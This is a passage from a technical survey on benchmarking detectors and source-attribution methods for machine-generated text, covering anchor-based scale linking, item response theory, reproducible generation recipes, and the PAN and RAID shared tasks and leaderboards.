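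Anchor texts, which stay the same in successive test sets, solve this problem. They should have the same difficulty in both sets, so any difference between their two estimates shows how the scales differ:

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. B is the anchors' mean difficulty on the old scale minus A times their mean difficulty on the new one.

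Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new one. Then A is 2 and B is 0 − 2 × (−0.5), or 1. A method with an ability of 0.25 on the new scale has an ability of 2 × 0.25 + 1, or 1.5, on the old one.

Methods run on both sets can serve the same purpose as the anchors, with the methods' abilities used in place of the anchors' difficulties. Each method must have the same parameters and settings on both sets. A classifier retrained for the new set is a new method, even if its name and code are the same.

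Both EvoBench papers tested Binoculars, which gives an informal link of this kind between their results. SPADE beat Binoculars by 0.12 when Falcon-7B supplied the probabilities. WaveDetect beat it by 0.01 to 0.04 on three families and lost by 0.02 on Gemini. This suggests that SPADE is stronger, but only if Binoculars is about equally hard to beat on both selections, which one shared detector can't show.

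Unlike in school exams, the difficulty of attributing a text depends on the other candidates. Adding Llama 3.1 to the candidates makes a text by Llama 2 harder to attribute, so the text no longer works as an anchor. One way to avoid this is to score the anchors with the old candidate set only. ATLAS, for example, gives each family a separate score, so a researcher could ignore the families added later and take the highest score among the rest.

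### Item response theory applied to 14 detectors

*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 14 detectors and 32,000 texts. Half the texts were research abstracts, stories, news articles and reviews written by humans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the other half, each continuing from the first 30 words of human texts.

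A single ranking of the 14 detectors is unsatisfactory because their ordinary scores depend on the metric and the type of text. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC and the lowest F1. A detector that uses the rank of each word had an AUROC of 0.88 on research abstracts but 0.51 on reviews.

Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each detector five abilities instead of one, and each text five difficulties and five discriminations. They chose five dimensions by comparing how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted held-out answers. In practice, one dimension dominates. All 14 detectors have their largest ability on it, ranging from 0.49 to 2.00, and no other ability is above 0.32.

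A higher value on that main ability doesn't always mean a better detector. DetectGPT has the lowest value, despite its AUROC and the third-highest accuracy. On another dimension, detectors with higher values were usually less accurate (rank correlation −0.90). With several dimensions, "ability" is a position in a fitted space, so a user can't just pick the detector with the most ability.

Zhao and colleagues also used the estimates to shorten the benchmark. They grouped texts of similar difficulty and discrimination into 12 clusters, then kept the 174 texts nearest the centre of each. The detectors' relative accuracy on the resulting 2,088 texts, 6.5% of the total, was largely the same as on the full benchmark.

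They didn't preserve the accuracies themselves, which rose for several detectors. One reason may be that the subset has 1,243 human texts and 845 machine texts. A detector that labeled every text human would score 60% on the subset and 50% on the full set. Scores on the subset therefore aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

A random subset would be a useful baseline for judging clustering. With 2,088 random texts, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, while the 14 detectors' accuracies range from 50.5% to 65.6%. Random selection would therefore also preserve much of the ranking, so clustering is worthwhile only if it preserves the ranking clearly better.

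The model estimates ten numbers for each text from only 14 right-or-wrong answers, one from each detector, so the results must depend heavily on the assumptions built into the fitting. The same 14 detectors also determined which texts went into the subset, and Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested it on other detectors.

The thresholds are another weakness. The study turned scores into right or wrong answers by setting each detector's threshold where the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was largest on the same 32,000 texts. A different threshold would change which texts count as difficult.

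The reported F1 scores are also inconsistent. A RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT answers has an F1 of 0.637 on all texts but between 0.046 and 0.447 on each of the four kinds of writing. With the same thresholds and the same positive class, the overall F1 would lie between the lowest and highest of the four, so something changed between the two sets of results.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of the four kinds of writing. They don't link the separate scales, and they warn against comparing abilities across the models.

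Applying the theory to attribution would require each method's answer on every text, and the number of methods would again be a limit. Ko and colleagues compared only ten on MAABench. With so few methods, the data can probably support estimates of only one ability per method and one difficulty per text.

### Do old anchors stay informative?

An anchor helps only if some methods get it wrong. In the one-dimensional model, the information a text gives about a method's ability is a²p(1 − p), which is largest when the method is right half the time. The best methods are right on about 99.8% of the texts in OpenTuringBench's main test. If those texts are all equally difficult, it would take about 125 of them to give as much information about such a method as one ideal anchor. ATLAS scores 84.3% on new versions in MAABench, and at that accuracy two texts would be enough. Anchors should therefore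 come from the harder parts of a benchmark, though not from tests where most methods are close to guessing.

Good anchors also become less useful over time. As methods improve, p approaches 1 and the anchors stop providing information. Published anchors can end up in a new method's training data, which makes them easier for that method alone. Anchors can also become harder. For example, ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 were harder for the detector that Wang and colleagues trained on its September answers. Methods trained on current models may do worse on old text without being worse methods, and the link would then underestimate them.

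Maintainers can check whether the anchors have kept their relative difficulty by plotting their new difficulties against their old ones. Anchors that have kept it lie close to a straight line. Maintainers can drop a few that lie far from the line, but if many do, the two test sets don't measure the same ability and no formula will convert scores from one to the other.

Replacing some of the anchors in each release keeps the set of anchors informative, but the first and last releases may then have no texts in common. They then have to be linked through every release in between, and the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 on the ability scale, the standard error over four links is 0.2, and a difference of 0.3 between an old method and a new one could easily be due to chance.

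## Publishing the generation procedure along with the texts

Successive test sets are easier to link if maintainers can make the new texts the way they made the old ones. To do that, they need a generation recipe, which is the full written procedure, including the seed texts, prompts, models, settings and filters. Some researchers argue that the recipe itself should be the benchmark.

### The argument for recipes

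Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make this case for AI use in academic publishing, where a conference wants to know whether an author or reviewer broke its rules. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fixed collections of text age quickly, because models, prompts and people's editing habits change.
2. Whether a text breaks a rule depends on how it came about. A conference may let a model correct the grammar of a review but forbid it to write one, and the two reviews can read alike.
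3. Rules differ between conferences and change over time, so the labels "human" and "machine" don't settle whether anyone broke one.
4. A recipe starts from human material, such as a reviewer's notes, applies known human and machine steps, and labels the result under a stated rule.
5. When a new model comes out, researchers can run the recipe again. When a rule changes, they can relabel the texts they already have.
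6. The benchmark should therefore be the recipe and not a fixed collection.

The first premise also holds for source attribution, but the second and third mostly don't, because the rules don't affect which model wrote a text. Something like relabeling is still possible, since maintainers who record exact model versions can later group them into families.

The fifth premise is the weak one because some procedures need a person to work on the text after the model does. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe seven ways of producing a peer review, and several include such a step. In one, the model summarises a reviewer's notes and the reviewer then writes the review. Researchers can reuse the notes with a new model, but they need reviewers again to write the reviews. Attribution benchmarks usually avoid this problem because the human text comes first and models carry out every later step.

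The paper contains a protocol but no texts or results from it, so the argument is untested in its own field. Its list of what to store for every review is still useful: the manuscript, the rule, the prompts, the model's output, the edited version and the final submission.

### An earlier case for tests that can change

Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a detection experiment in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*. They imitated someone spreading false news in short posts. Six small open models continued CNN articles from their first ten words, and the researchers cut each text to 500 characters.

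They expected the results for Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, to resemble RAID's results for news articles by Mistral's chat model. The table gives the percentage of machine-generated texts detected, using thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts.

| Detector and condition | RAID | Short posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, unaltered text | 99 | 57 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, unaltered text | 99 | 86 |
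| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, repetition penalty | 50 | 26 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, repetition penalty | 40 | 24 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, paraphrased text | 95 | 45 |

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues concluded that large fixed collections are a poor guide to any particular use. They called for dynamic tests that people can run on their own kind of text and against the attacks they expect, and published code for building these tests.

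Such a test needs new human texts as well as new machine ones. One trained detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the human-written articles from CNN but 40% of those from the BBC. A procedure that updates only the generators would not reveal this failure.

The table also shows the danger of relying on recipes. The two procedures look alike in outline, yet their scores differ by up to 50 points. The seed articles, text lengths, prompts and exact models all differed, and the published figures don't show which of these mattered most. A later researcher who follows a recipe only roughly could get an equally large difference in scores.

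The published generation procedure should include decoding settings. When Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues raised Zephyr's temperature to 1.2, the share of texts that Fast-DetectGPT detected fell from 86% to 54%. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), which varied the decoding settings of Llama-3.2-3B, also concludes that detection benchmarks need to cover a wider range of settings.

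### MAABench as a recipe

MAABench shows how much of a recipe an outsider can repeat in practice. The table follows the steps that Ko and colleagues took.

| Step | What they did | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect seed texts | 8,500 from each of four public collections and 750 from each of two others, with the revisions recorded | Yes |
| Identify them | Gave each seed a code computed from its text | Yes |
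| Write the prompts | Combined a shared instruction with metadata, such as a headline or a product's name and rating | Yes |
| Generate | Temperature 0.7, at most 512 tokens, reasoning off or at its lowest | Llama and Mistral: yes. GPT, Claude and Gemini: only while the API offers the same version and settings |
| Retry | Allowed up to three attempts per prompt | As for generation |
| Filter | Kept texts close to 90–220 words in which at least half the tokens were alphabetic | Yes, with the exact limits |
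| Match | Kept a seed only if every model produced an acceptable text | Only with every model's results |

The first two steps protect against changes that are easy to miss. The owners of a public collection may correct or delete entries, so Ko and colleagues name the exact revision they used. Anyone can check a single text against its identifier, because a changed text would produce a different identifier.

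"Yes" in the generation row means new texts from the same distribution, not exact copies.

Even this careful description leaves out how far a text's length may fall outside the target of 90–220 words. At least 5% of Gemini's texts have 226 words or more, so the upper limit must be at least 226. The description also omits top-p and the reasoning level chosen for each model. Anyone repeating the work would have to find these details in the code or guess them.

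### What a model's name should record

The generator's name is often the least complete part of a generation procedure. MAABench lists "GPT-5.4", which identifies a version but not a dated snapshot. Its Mistral names are more precise. "Small-3.2-24B-2506", for example, includes the model's size and release month.

The two book benchmarks show how model names can become less specific when one project borrows another's procedure. Shetty and colleagues list the identifiers they sent to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. These include "gemini-2.5-pro" and "deepseek-chat-v3-0324", which ends in a date. *MultiGhostBench* follows their procedure but lists its Gemini models only as "gemini-pro" and "gemini-flash". It cites the same Gemini report as Shetty and colleagues, which suggests version 2.5, but readers shouldn't have to infer the version from a citation.

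For models without dated names, maintainers can at least record the first and last days they generated text. If the developer later announces a change, readers can tell which texts came before it.

### What one new version costs

A new version of a known family belongs in the two MAABench tests that cover newer versions. The version-shift test has 1,980 seeds and the joint test has 1,441, so the new model must write 3,421 texts.

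Claude writes the longest texts, averaging 199 words. At about 1.33 tokens per English word, a model that wrote as much would produce

3,421 × 199 × 1.33 ≈ 905,000 output tokens.

According to Shetty and colleagues, GPT-5.1 cost $10 per million output tokens and about $1.30 per million input tokens in September 2025. At those prices, the output would cost about $9. The instructions and metadata might add 200 tokens per request, or roughly another dollar in total. Retries and any reasoning the provider charges for would add a little more.

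A new family costs far more than a new version because it also needs training texts. Each family in MAABench has 45,704 texts, more than 13 times as many as one added version, so a new family would cost about $130 at the same prices. Every trained attribution method would also need retraining to learn the new label, which isn't necessary for a new version of an existing family because its texts are used only for testing.

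Books are much more expensive to generate. Shetty and colleagues spent about $530 on 325 books, including $155 on 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MultiGhostBench* cost $972, including $760 for Gemini Pro. Updating the Gemini Pro texts in six languages could cost about 75 times as much as adding a version to MAABench.

Most of the money pays for the generation process rather than the books' final text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 books average 88,100 words and total about 3.2 million tokens, which would cost about $32 at $10 per million. The other $123 must have gone on the rest of the process. The model took an average of 46 steps per book, each with the outline and a summary in its prompt.

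That process also makes a book harder to regenerate than a short text. Each segment depends on the ones before it, so a different sentence in chapter one can change everything that follows. If maintainers save the outlines and summaries as well as the finished books, later researchers can at least rerun a single step from the same starting point.

### A new model can change old scores

Applied strictly, MAABench's matching rule can remove older models' texts when a new model fails, even though the older scores depend on those texts.

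If a new model fails on 43 of the 1,441 seeds in the joint test (3%), the rule removes 43 × 15 = 645 of the 21,615 old texts. ATLAS attributed 74.3% of the old texts correctly. With no change to ATLAS or the remaining texts, its score would rise to 76.6% if it had been wrong on all 645 removed texts, or fall to 73.5% if it had been right on all of them.

The real shift would probably be smaller, but it might not be random. For example, a cautious model might refuse to write about weapons, and its short refusals would fail the length filter. The test would then lose all the other models' texts about weapons too.

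A better rule for updates is to leave the old texts unchanged and record the new model's failures as missing. Researchers can score the new model on the seeds it completed. When they compare it directly with an older model, they can use only the seeds that both completed.

### MGTEVAL: one pipeline for many detectors

A published generation procedure standardises only how an experiment's texts are produced. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform that also covers training and scoring. The platform includes 26 methods for detecting machine text and 12 attacks, which alter machine texts to make them harder to detect.

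A user supplies human texts and chooses a model, prompt and decoding settings. The platform generates the machine texts, alters those in the test set to evade detection if the user asks, trains or calibrates the detectors, and reports their accuracy and speed. It sets each detector's threshold before the test and uses the same threshold on altered and unaltered texts. Every run saves its configuration, random seed and output files, which make up most of what a published generation procedure should include.

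Li and colleagues tried the platform on 2,000 texts, half of them human texts from SemEval-2024 and half generated by a small Qwen model. They used only 200 for testing. Longformer, a language model trained as a detector, had the highest accuracy at 99.5%, three texts ahead of RAiDAr at 98.0%. They also report true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which can't be measured with about 100 human texts because a single wrongly flagged text already makes the rate about 1%.

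Two other results suggest that a shared pipeline can also spread mistakes. A detector based on entropy has an accuracy of 72.5% but an AUROC of only 0.18. The platform probably calibrated the detector to treat low scores as a sign of machine text, but calculated the AUROC as if high scores were the sign. With the scores reversed, the AUROC would be 0.82. RADAR has an AUROC of 0.16, although it scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the EvoBench releases compared earlier. Its scores may also be reversed, or it may have failed on these texts.

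Rerunning the generation procedure can also reproduce flaws in the data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found double spaces and line breaks in SemEval-2024's human arXiv abstracts. If Li and colleagues' sample includes any of these abstracts, newly generated Qwen text would differ from them in formatting as well as wording.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a common pipeline may not preserve every detector's original settings, so its results can differ from those in the original papers. They leave source attribution to future work. The saved configurations would suit attribution just as well, but the platform's standard data format labels texts only as human or machine. An attribution version would have to use the model's name as the label, which the platform already stores with each text.

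### Is a rerun still the same test?

Rerunning a generation procedure produces a different test, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia don't discuss how this affects comparisons with earlier scores. Repeating EvoBench's procedure with the same models and settings barely changed detectors' scores, but a new generator can change them far more, and adding one is usually the reason for the rerun.

Maintainers have three ways to keep results comparable:

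| Approach | What it allows | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and date each release | Fair comparison of methods tested on the same release | Storage | Doesn't connect one release with the next |
| Keep an overlap | A statistical link through shared texts | Some old texts in every new release | The shared texts can become too easy or enter training data |
| Rerun old methods | Direct comparison of old and new methods on new texts | Working code and saved trained models | Some methods are no longer available |

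Rerunning old methods gives the best evidence because it doesn't require assuming how difficult the shared texts are. The compute required is also manageable for short texts. Scoring one added version of MAABench with ATLAS would require running the method's 7-billion-parameter model five times on each of 3,421 texts, once per family.

Researchers still need the frozen release as a check. Before testing an old method on new texts, they should run it on the old ones and confirm that they get the published score. If they don't, they have probably changed the method somewhere, and its score on the new texts will be misleading.

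An overlap is most useful for methods that nobody can rerun, which include many commercial detectors. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues reported testing version "base-2024-04-04" of GPTZero. Readers therefore know which version produced the score, but they can test it on new texts only if the company still offers it. Otherwise, later scores can be compared with that one only through the old texts.

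### A worked update

Suppose MAABench's maintainers want to add a GPT model newer than GPT-5.6-terra. The example below uses the version-shift test, with real figures for the first release and invented figures for the new model.

1. They freeze release 1, including every method's answer to every text.
2. They send the new model the same 1,980 prompts with the original settings and save every attempt. It produces acceptable texts for 1,970.
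3. They add these 1,970 texts and leave the 29,700 old ones unchanged. Release 2 has 31,670 texts.
4. They check that the saved copy of ATLAS still scores 84.3% on release 1, then run it on the new texts without retraining. It attributes 1,182 of them, or 60%, to GPT.
5. They calculate its score on release 2. ATLAS was right on about 25,037 old texts, so it now has 26,219 right out of 31,670, or 82.8%.

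Suppose a new method scores 84.0% on release 2. It looks slightly worse than ATLAS when compared with ATLAS's published 84.3%, but it is 1.2 points better when both are tested on the same texts.

The update also gives GPT four of the 16 test versions, while every other family has three. The maintainers can correct for this by averaging within each family first, or by adding a new version to all five families at once. The second option would require 17,105 texts across both tests, or about 4.5 million output tokens at Claude's average length.

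The test becomes harder with every release, because the training versions stay the same while the newest test versions get further from them. At some point the maintainers will want newer training texts, which means generating 35,441 new texts per family, including those for validation and for the in-distribution and domain-shift tests. They should then score both the old and the retrained methods on the same release before dropping the old ones.

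The record of an update should contain at least the following:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Release | Number, date, and lists of the texts added, removed and left unchanged |
| Generator | Exact name requested, any version name the API returned, the provider, and the first and last dates of generation |
| Open-weight models | Revision of the weights, software version, numerical precision and random seeds |
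| Seed texts | Revision of each collection and the identifier of every text |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and user message |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty, token limit and reasoning level, including any left at their defaults |
| Attempts | Every output, accepted or rejected, with the reason for rejection |
| Filter | The code and its exact limits |
| Methods | Saved model or commercial version, and the score on both releases |

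Rejected outputs are easy to throw away, but they are hard to replace once the model that wrote them is retired. If they are kept, a later maintainer can loosen the length limit or change the matching rule without generating the texts again.

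## Shared tasks, leaderboards and hidden test sets

La Cava and Tagarelli compared attribution methods on OpenTuringBench, and Ko and colleagues did so on MAABench. Each team included a method of its own. Nothing suggests that either comparison was unfair, but researchers have more practice getting good results from a method they built than from other methods. They also have the test labels while they make their final adjustments.

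An outside organiser removes most of that conflict. In a shared task, the organiser sets a problem and a deadline, then scores every team's entry on the same texts with the same code. A leaderboard works the same way but has no deadline. The best-developed shared tasks and leaderboards test detection, while attribution has had only occasional competitions.

### Sending predictions or sending software

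Entrants can send in either their answers or a program.

If teams submit answers, the organiser publishes the test texts without labels, and each team runs its method itself and uploads its predictions. This is cheap, and teams can use any hardware or commercial model. But teams can read the test texts, and the organiser can't later run their methods on other texts.

If entrants send a program, the organiser runs it on texts they never see. The PAN lab, which has held competitions in text forensics since 2007, mostly works this way. Entrants to its Voight-Kampff detection task pack their software into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and upload it to the TIRA platform. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,100 such submissions since 2012.

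Under the rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), TIRA runs each program in a sandbox without internet access. Each line of the input file contains only an identifier and a text. For each text, the program returns a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), where exactly 0.5 means undecided.

The sandbox stops a program from searching the web for the human texts, many of which come from news sites or old novels. PAN also forbids answers that depend on the other texts in the file. Without that rule, a program could score the whole file and flag the top three-quarters. This would work well if three-quarters of the texts were machine-written, but someone checking a single essay couldn't do it.

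Both ways of entering have led to errors. One of PAN's 2025 subtasks asked entrants to sort texts into six degrees of human–AI collaboration and upload the labels. The text identifiers ran from 0 to 141,410 with 655 gaps, but several teams numbered their answers consecutively, which attached labels to the wrong texts. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) realigned and rescored the files in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*. One team's average recall rose from 32.9% to 60.6%. The official ranking used the files as submitted and placed that team 18th, although its corrected score would have been enough for third.

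Submitted software can also fail in other ways. In 2024, three detectors failed on texts cut to 35 words because their developers had assumed a minimum length. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, replaced the missing scores with the average score of the other systems. In 2026, a platform mix-up kept one team's program for a different PAN task out of the official evaluation, according to Condrey (2026) in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*.

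A sandbox also excludes any method that calls a commercial model. PAN made an exception for a new 2026 task on reasoning trajectories (the step-by-step working that leads to an answer) and accepted prediction files. Condrey won the source detection subtask with a macro-F1 of 0.85. The winning system asked Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether a human or an AI had written each solution, and used a small trained classifier to settle disagreements. The classifier alone scored 0.69.

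TIRA couldn't have run the winning system. That system depends on two Anthropic models, so nobody will be able to rerun it after Anthropic withdraws either one, whereas a container that includes its own model can run for as long as somebody keeps it.

### PAN's detection task from 2024 to 2026

The official overviews cover the first two years. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026), a paper by an entrant, gives the final ranking for 2026. PPMd, in the table, is a simple baseline that uses how well texts compress.

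| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One human and one machine text | One text | One text |
| Generators | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Mixtral, Qwen 1.5 and others | GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and others | GPT-4o added to the news texts; unannounced new models in the test |
| Teams ranked | 30 | 24 | At least 13 |
| Score | Mean of five measures, less half a standard deviation | Mean of five measures | Mean of five measures |
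| Best score | 0.924 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| PPMd baseline | 0.544 | 0.790 | 0.814 |
| Previous winner on the new test | – | Not in the ranking | 0.968 |

PAN keeps up with new models better than most fixed benchmarks. Fourteen models generated the new texts for 2025, and PAN had used only one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in 2024. Another, GPT-4.5, had come out about three months before the deadline.

The task and the scoring changed between years, so the best scores in the table don't show progress followed by a setback. The pairs made the 2024 task easier, but PAN also tested the detectors on 70 variants of the data and penalised those whose results varied a lot. The PPMd baseline gained almost 0.25 between 2024 and 2025, probably mostly because of the new task and scoring.

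The 2026 results can be compared with the 2025 ones because PAN reran the 2025 winner, mdok, on the 2026 texts. mdok is a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for detection. It scored 0.989 on the 2025 texts and 0.968 on the 2026 texts, level with the third-placed team. The 2026 winner scored 0.975, only 0.007 higher than mdok on the same texts, so a year of new entries improved very little on the previous year's software. Comparing only the two winners' published scores, 0.989 and 0.975, would wrongly suggest that the 2026 winner was worse than mdok.

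The rerun was possible because entrants had submitted working programs. PAN didn't report a similar rerun for 2025. It would have been awkward, because the 2024 programs took two texts as input and the 2025 task supplied one at a time.

### New detectors on the old test

TIRA also lets entrants try new software on the previous year's texts. Thorat tested three detectors this way. Two are trained language models, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, and the third adjusts ModernBERT's scores with a separate calibration step.

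| Detector | PAN score, 2025 test | PAN score, 2026 test | AUROC, 2025 test | AUROC, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.977 | 0.882 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| ModernBERT, calibrated | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| ModernBERT | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.984 | 0.994 |

DeBERTa was the best of the three on the 2025 texts and the worst on the 2026 ones. Its AUROC hardly moved, so it still ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly, but its scores shifted relative to 0.5, the threshold PAN uses to separate human from machine texts.

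PAN's test is harsher than RAID's, which sets thresholds on the test set itself, and is closer to ordinary use. Like DeBERTa, Condrey's best detector scored lower on newer texts, falling from 0.979 on the 2025 texts to 0.891 on the 2026 ones.

Calibration raised ModernBERT's score on both of PAN's main tests but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.911 on the 2026 texts from ELOQUENT, a partner lab whose participants try to write machine text that escapes detection. Thorat's calibration data included 2,000 texts from PAN's 2025 training set, and PAN warns that its 2026 training data repeats some of the 2025 news texts. Some of the gain may come from calibrating on PAN's own material. Keeping this year's texts secret doesn't prevent such gains when last year's texts are public and similar.

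### Are unfamiliar models the hard part?

PAN kept all texts by OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini out of the 2025 training data. The o1 texts still posed no particular problem, even for a simple word-frequency detector identical to one that had failed on o1 before. The organisers had expected otherwise, because they had found earlier that classifiers trained on other model families couldn't recognise o1's writing.

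Bevendorff and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training data included text from GPT-4.5, which may write in a similar way, and 300 o1 texts may have been too few. Either way, the apparent general weakness on new models depended on the particular training set.

Unusual prompts impaired detection more, and many detectors missed texts from a model that had been told to write like a seven-year-old. Paraphrasing the text with a separate program was also an effective way to evade detection. The detector mdok missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, although they were often too garbled for anyone to use.

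The choice of conditions also affected the 2024 ranking. One team came second on the unaltered texts but 14th when PAN averaged over all 70 variants. Another rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two rankings was 0.66. PAN had to estimate some teams' scores on short texts, including those of the team that fell, so that team's exact position is unreliable.

### A scale that starts at 0.73

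PAN's score is the average of AUROC, F1, Brier, C@1 and F0.5u. Brier is 1 minus the average squared error, so a detector that gives a human text a score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81 on that text. C@1 is accuracy with partial credit for undecided texts. F0.5u gives more weight to precision than F1 does and counts undecided machine texts as missed.

The average is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 2026 ranking, a rule that ignores the text and always answers "machine" scored 0.728. Its accuracy of 0.749 shows that about three-quarters of the test texts were machine-written. For such a rule, precision is 0.749 and recall is 1, so

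F1 = 2 × 0.749 / (0.749 + 1) ≈ 0.856.

The same calculation gives an F0.5u of about 0.788. The Brier measure is 0.749, the same as the accuracy, and AUROC is 0.5. The five measures average 0.728, and one team in the ranking has exactly these scores. If we rescale the scores so that 0.728 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, the winner's 0.975 becomes 0.91 and the seventh-placed team's 0.887 becomes 0.58.

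The average can also hide a high false positive rate. One detector in the 2025 ranking wrongly flagged every human text but still scored 0.870, slightly above the 0.863 of Binoculars, a well-known detector that PAN ran as a baseline. PAN listed false positive rates next to the ranking, including 0.6% for mdok, but didn't use them to rank the detectors.

### Which competitions test attribution?

| Arrangement | Question | Entrants send | Can the organiser rerun an entry? |
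|---|---|---|---|
| PAN Voight-Kampff | Human or machine? | Software | Yes |
| PAN source detection, 2026 | Human or machine? | Predictions | No |
| PAN collaboration subtask, 2025 | How did human and machine share the work? | Predictions | No |
| RAID leaderboard | Human or machine? | Predictions | No |
| SemEval-2024 Task 8, Subtask B | Which of five models, or a human? | Predictions | No |
| TuringBench leaderboard | Which of 19 models, or a human? Also detection | Code or a trained model | Yes, if it was kept |

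SemEval-2024 Task 8 grew out of the M4 dataset. In its Subtask B, entrants had to label each text as human or name the exact model that wrote it, from a closed list of ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, Cohere's model, Dolly and BLOOMz. The list aged quickly, since OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in the year of the competition. The human research abstracts also had line wrapping that would have made them easy to label as human, though it wouldn't have helped much in telling one model from another.

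M4GT-Bench, by much the same team, includes a similar attribution test alongside detection. Other researchers have since reused its texts in PAN's 2025 collaboration subtask, which took about 32,000 texts from M4GT-Bench and 286,000 from a dataset that extends it. Together these make up 88% of the subtask's training and development texts, but entrants had to predict the degree of collaboration rather than the model. The reuse could also carry over any flaws in the original human texts.

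None of the PAN tasks from 2024 to 2026 scored attribution. Other competitions have, including AuTexTification in 2023 and one at the Defactify workshop in 2025, but they don't form a yearly series in which an organiser reruns old methods on new models.

PAN would be well placed to start a shared task on attribution. Its training files already name the model that wrote each text, and its organisers record the same information for the test texts. Some entrants have already built attribution methods but used them only for detection. In 2024, one team trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each known model's texts and compared how well the copies predicted a new text, much as ATLAS later did with its add-ons. Another trained a model to name the author of each text, then reduced its answers to human or machine.

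An attribution version with surprise models would need an extra rule that either allows "none of these" as an answer or limits the surprise models to new versions of listed families.

### RAID's leaderboard

RAID is open all year. Entrants download the test texts and run their detector on them before submitting. The organisers keep the labels and calculate the scores. Dugan and colleagues provide a software package that runs a new detector on the data and evaluates it. In Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Dugan argues that public leaderboards have been key to progress in fields such as computer vision.

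Dugan and colleagues now describe the collection as more than 10 million documents in 11 genres with 12 kinds of attack, up from about 6 million documents, 8 genres and 11 attacks in 2024. It still covers 11 models, evidently the same ones as in the original paper. A new detector's position on the leaderboard therefore shows how well it handles text from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but is little evidence of how well it handles text from the models people use at the end of 2026.

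A detector's score on RAID also depends on whether it was trained on RAID. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a competition run on RAID, received 23 detectors from 9 teams over three months. Several detected more than 99% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas GPTZero detected 66.5% at the same rate in Dugan and colleagues' original tests.

The competition's training data deliberately covered every model and every kind of writing in the test, so the gap isn't evidence of an equally large improvement in detection. The organisers wanted to know whether one detector could handle a large but fixed set of models and kinds of writing, and they conclude that it can. That conclusion is fair, but the results don't show how well the same detectors would do on a model outside the eleven in the test.

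RAID's test set may also be too easy for trained detectors. Thorat reports that BERT-tiny, which has only 4 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.967 on it. Thorat suspects that such datasets contain superficial giveaways, though real differences in style could also explain the score. A leaderboard would be easier to interpret if it listed detectors trained on its own data separately from the rest.

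### Learning from the scores

Leaderboard scores can reveal hidden labels. If a leaderboard reports exact accuracy and allows unlimited entries, an entrant can change the answer for one text, resubmit, and learn that text's label from whether the score goes up or down. Submitting many versions and keeping the best one has a milder form of the same effect.

This effect shrinks as the test set grows. For a detector with 90% accuracy on 1,000 texts, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. If a team submits 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or 1.8 points, too high. On 100,000 texts, the gain would be less than 0.2 points. Real versions of one detector make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

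Condrey submitted 11 configurations to PAN's 2026 detection task, and PAN's rankings list each team's best. Luck can't have contributed much here, because the best configuration scored 0.891 on the main measure and another scored only 0.683. The rules of the 2025 collaboration subtask were stricter. Teams could upload several files during the test phase, but they saw no scores and only the last file counted.

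Those organisers then published the labels and kept the submission page open so that later researchers could compare their methods with the original entries. The page was still convenient for scoring, but a high score no longer ruled out that a method had been tuned on the published labels.

Unlabeled test texts are also useful to an entrant. In the reasoning task, the training data was all mathematics, but 84% of the test data came from other subjects. Condrey checked how often each feature occurred in the test texts and removed five that were absent, such as a "Final Answer" marker found in 93.6% of training solutions. Adapting to known texts is legitimate and sensible, but TIRA's entrants can't do it, and it gives a better score than the same classifier would have got on unseen texts.

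### The price of secrecy

Errors in a hidden test are hard to correct because outsiders can't see the texts and labels. An earlier draft of PAN's 2025 overview gave every detector a much lower score because of an error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts. The organisers found the error, corrected the ranking and said so in a footnote, but outsiders would have had little chance of noticing it.

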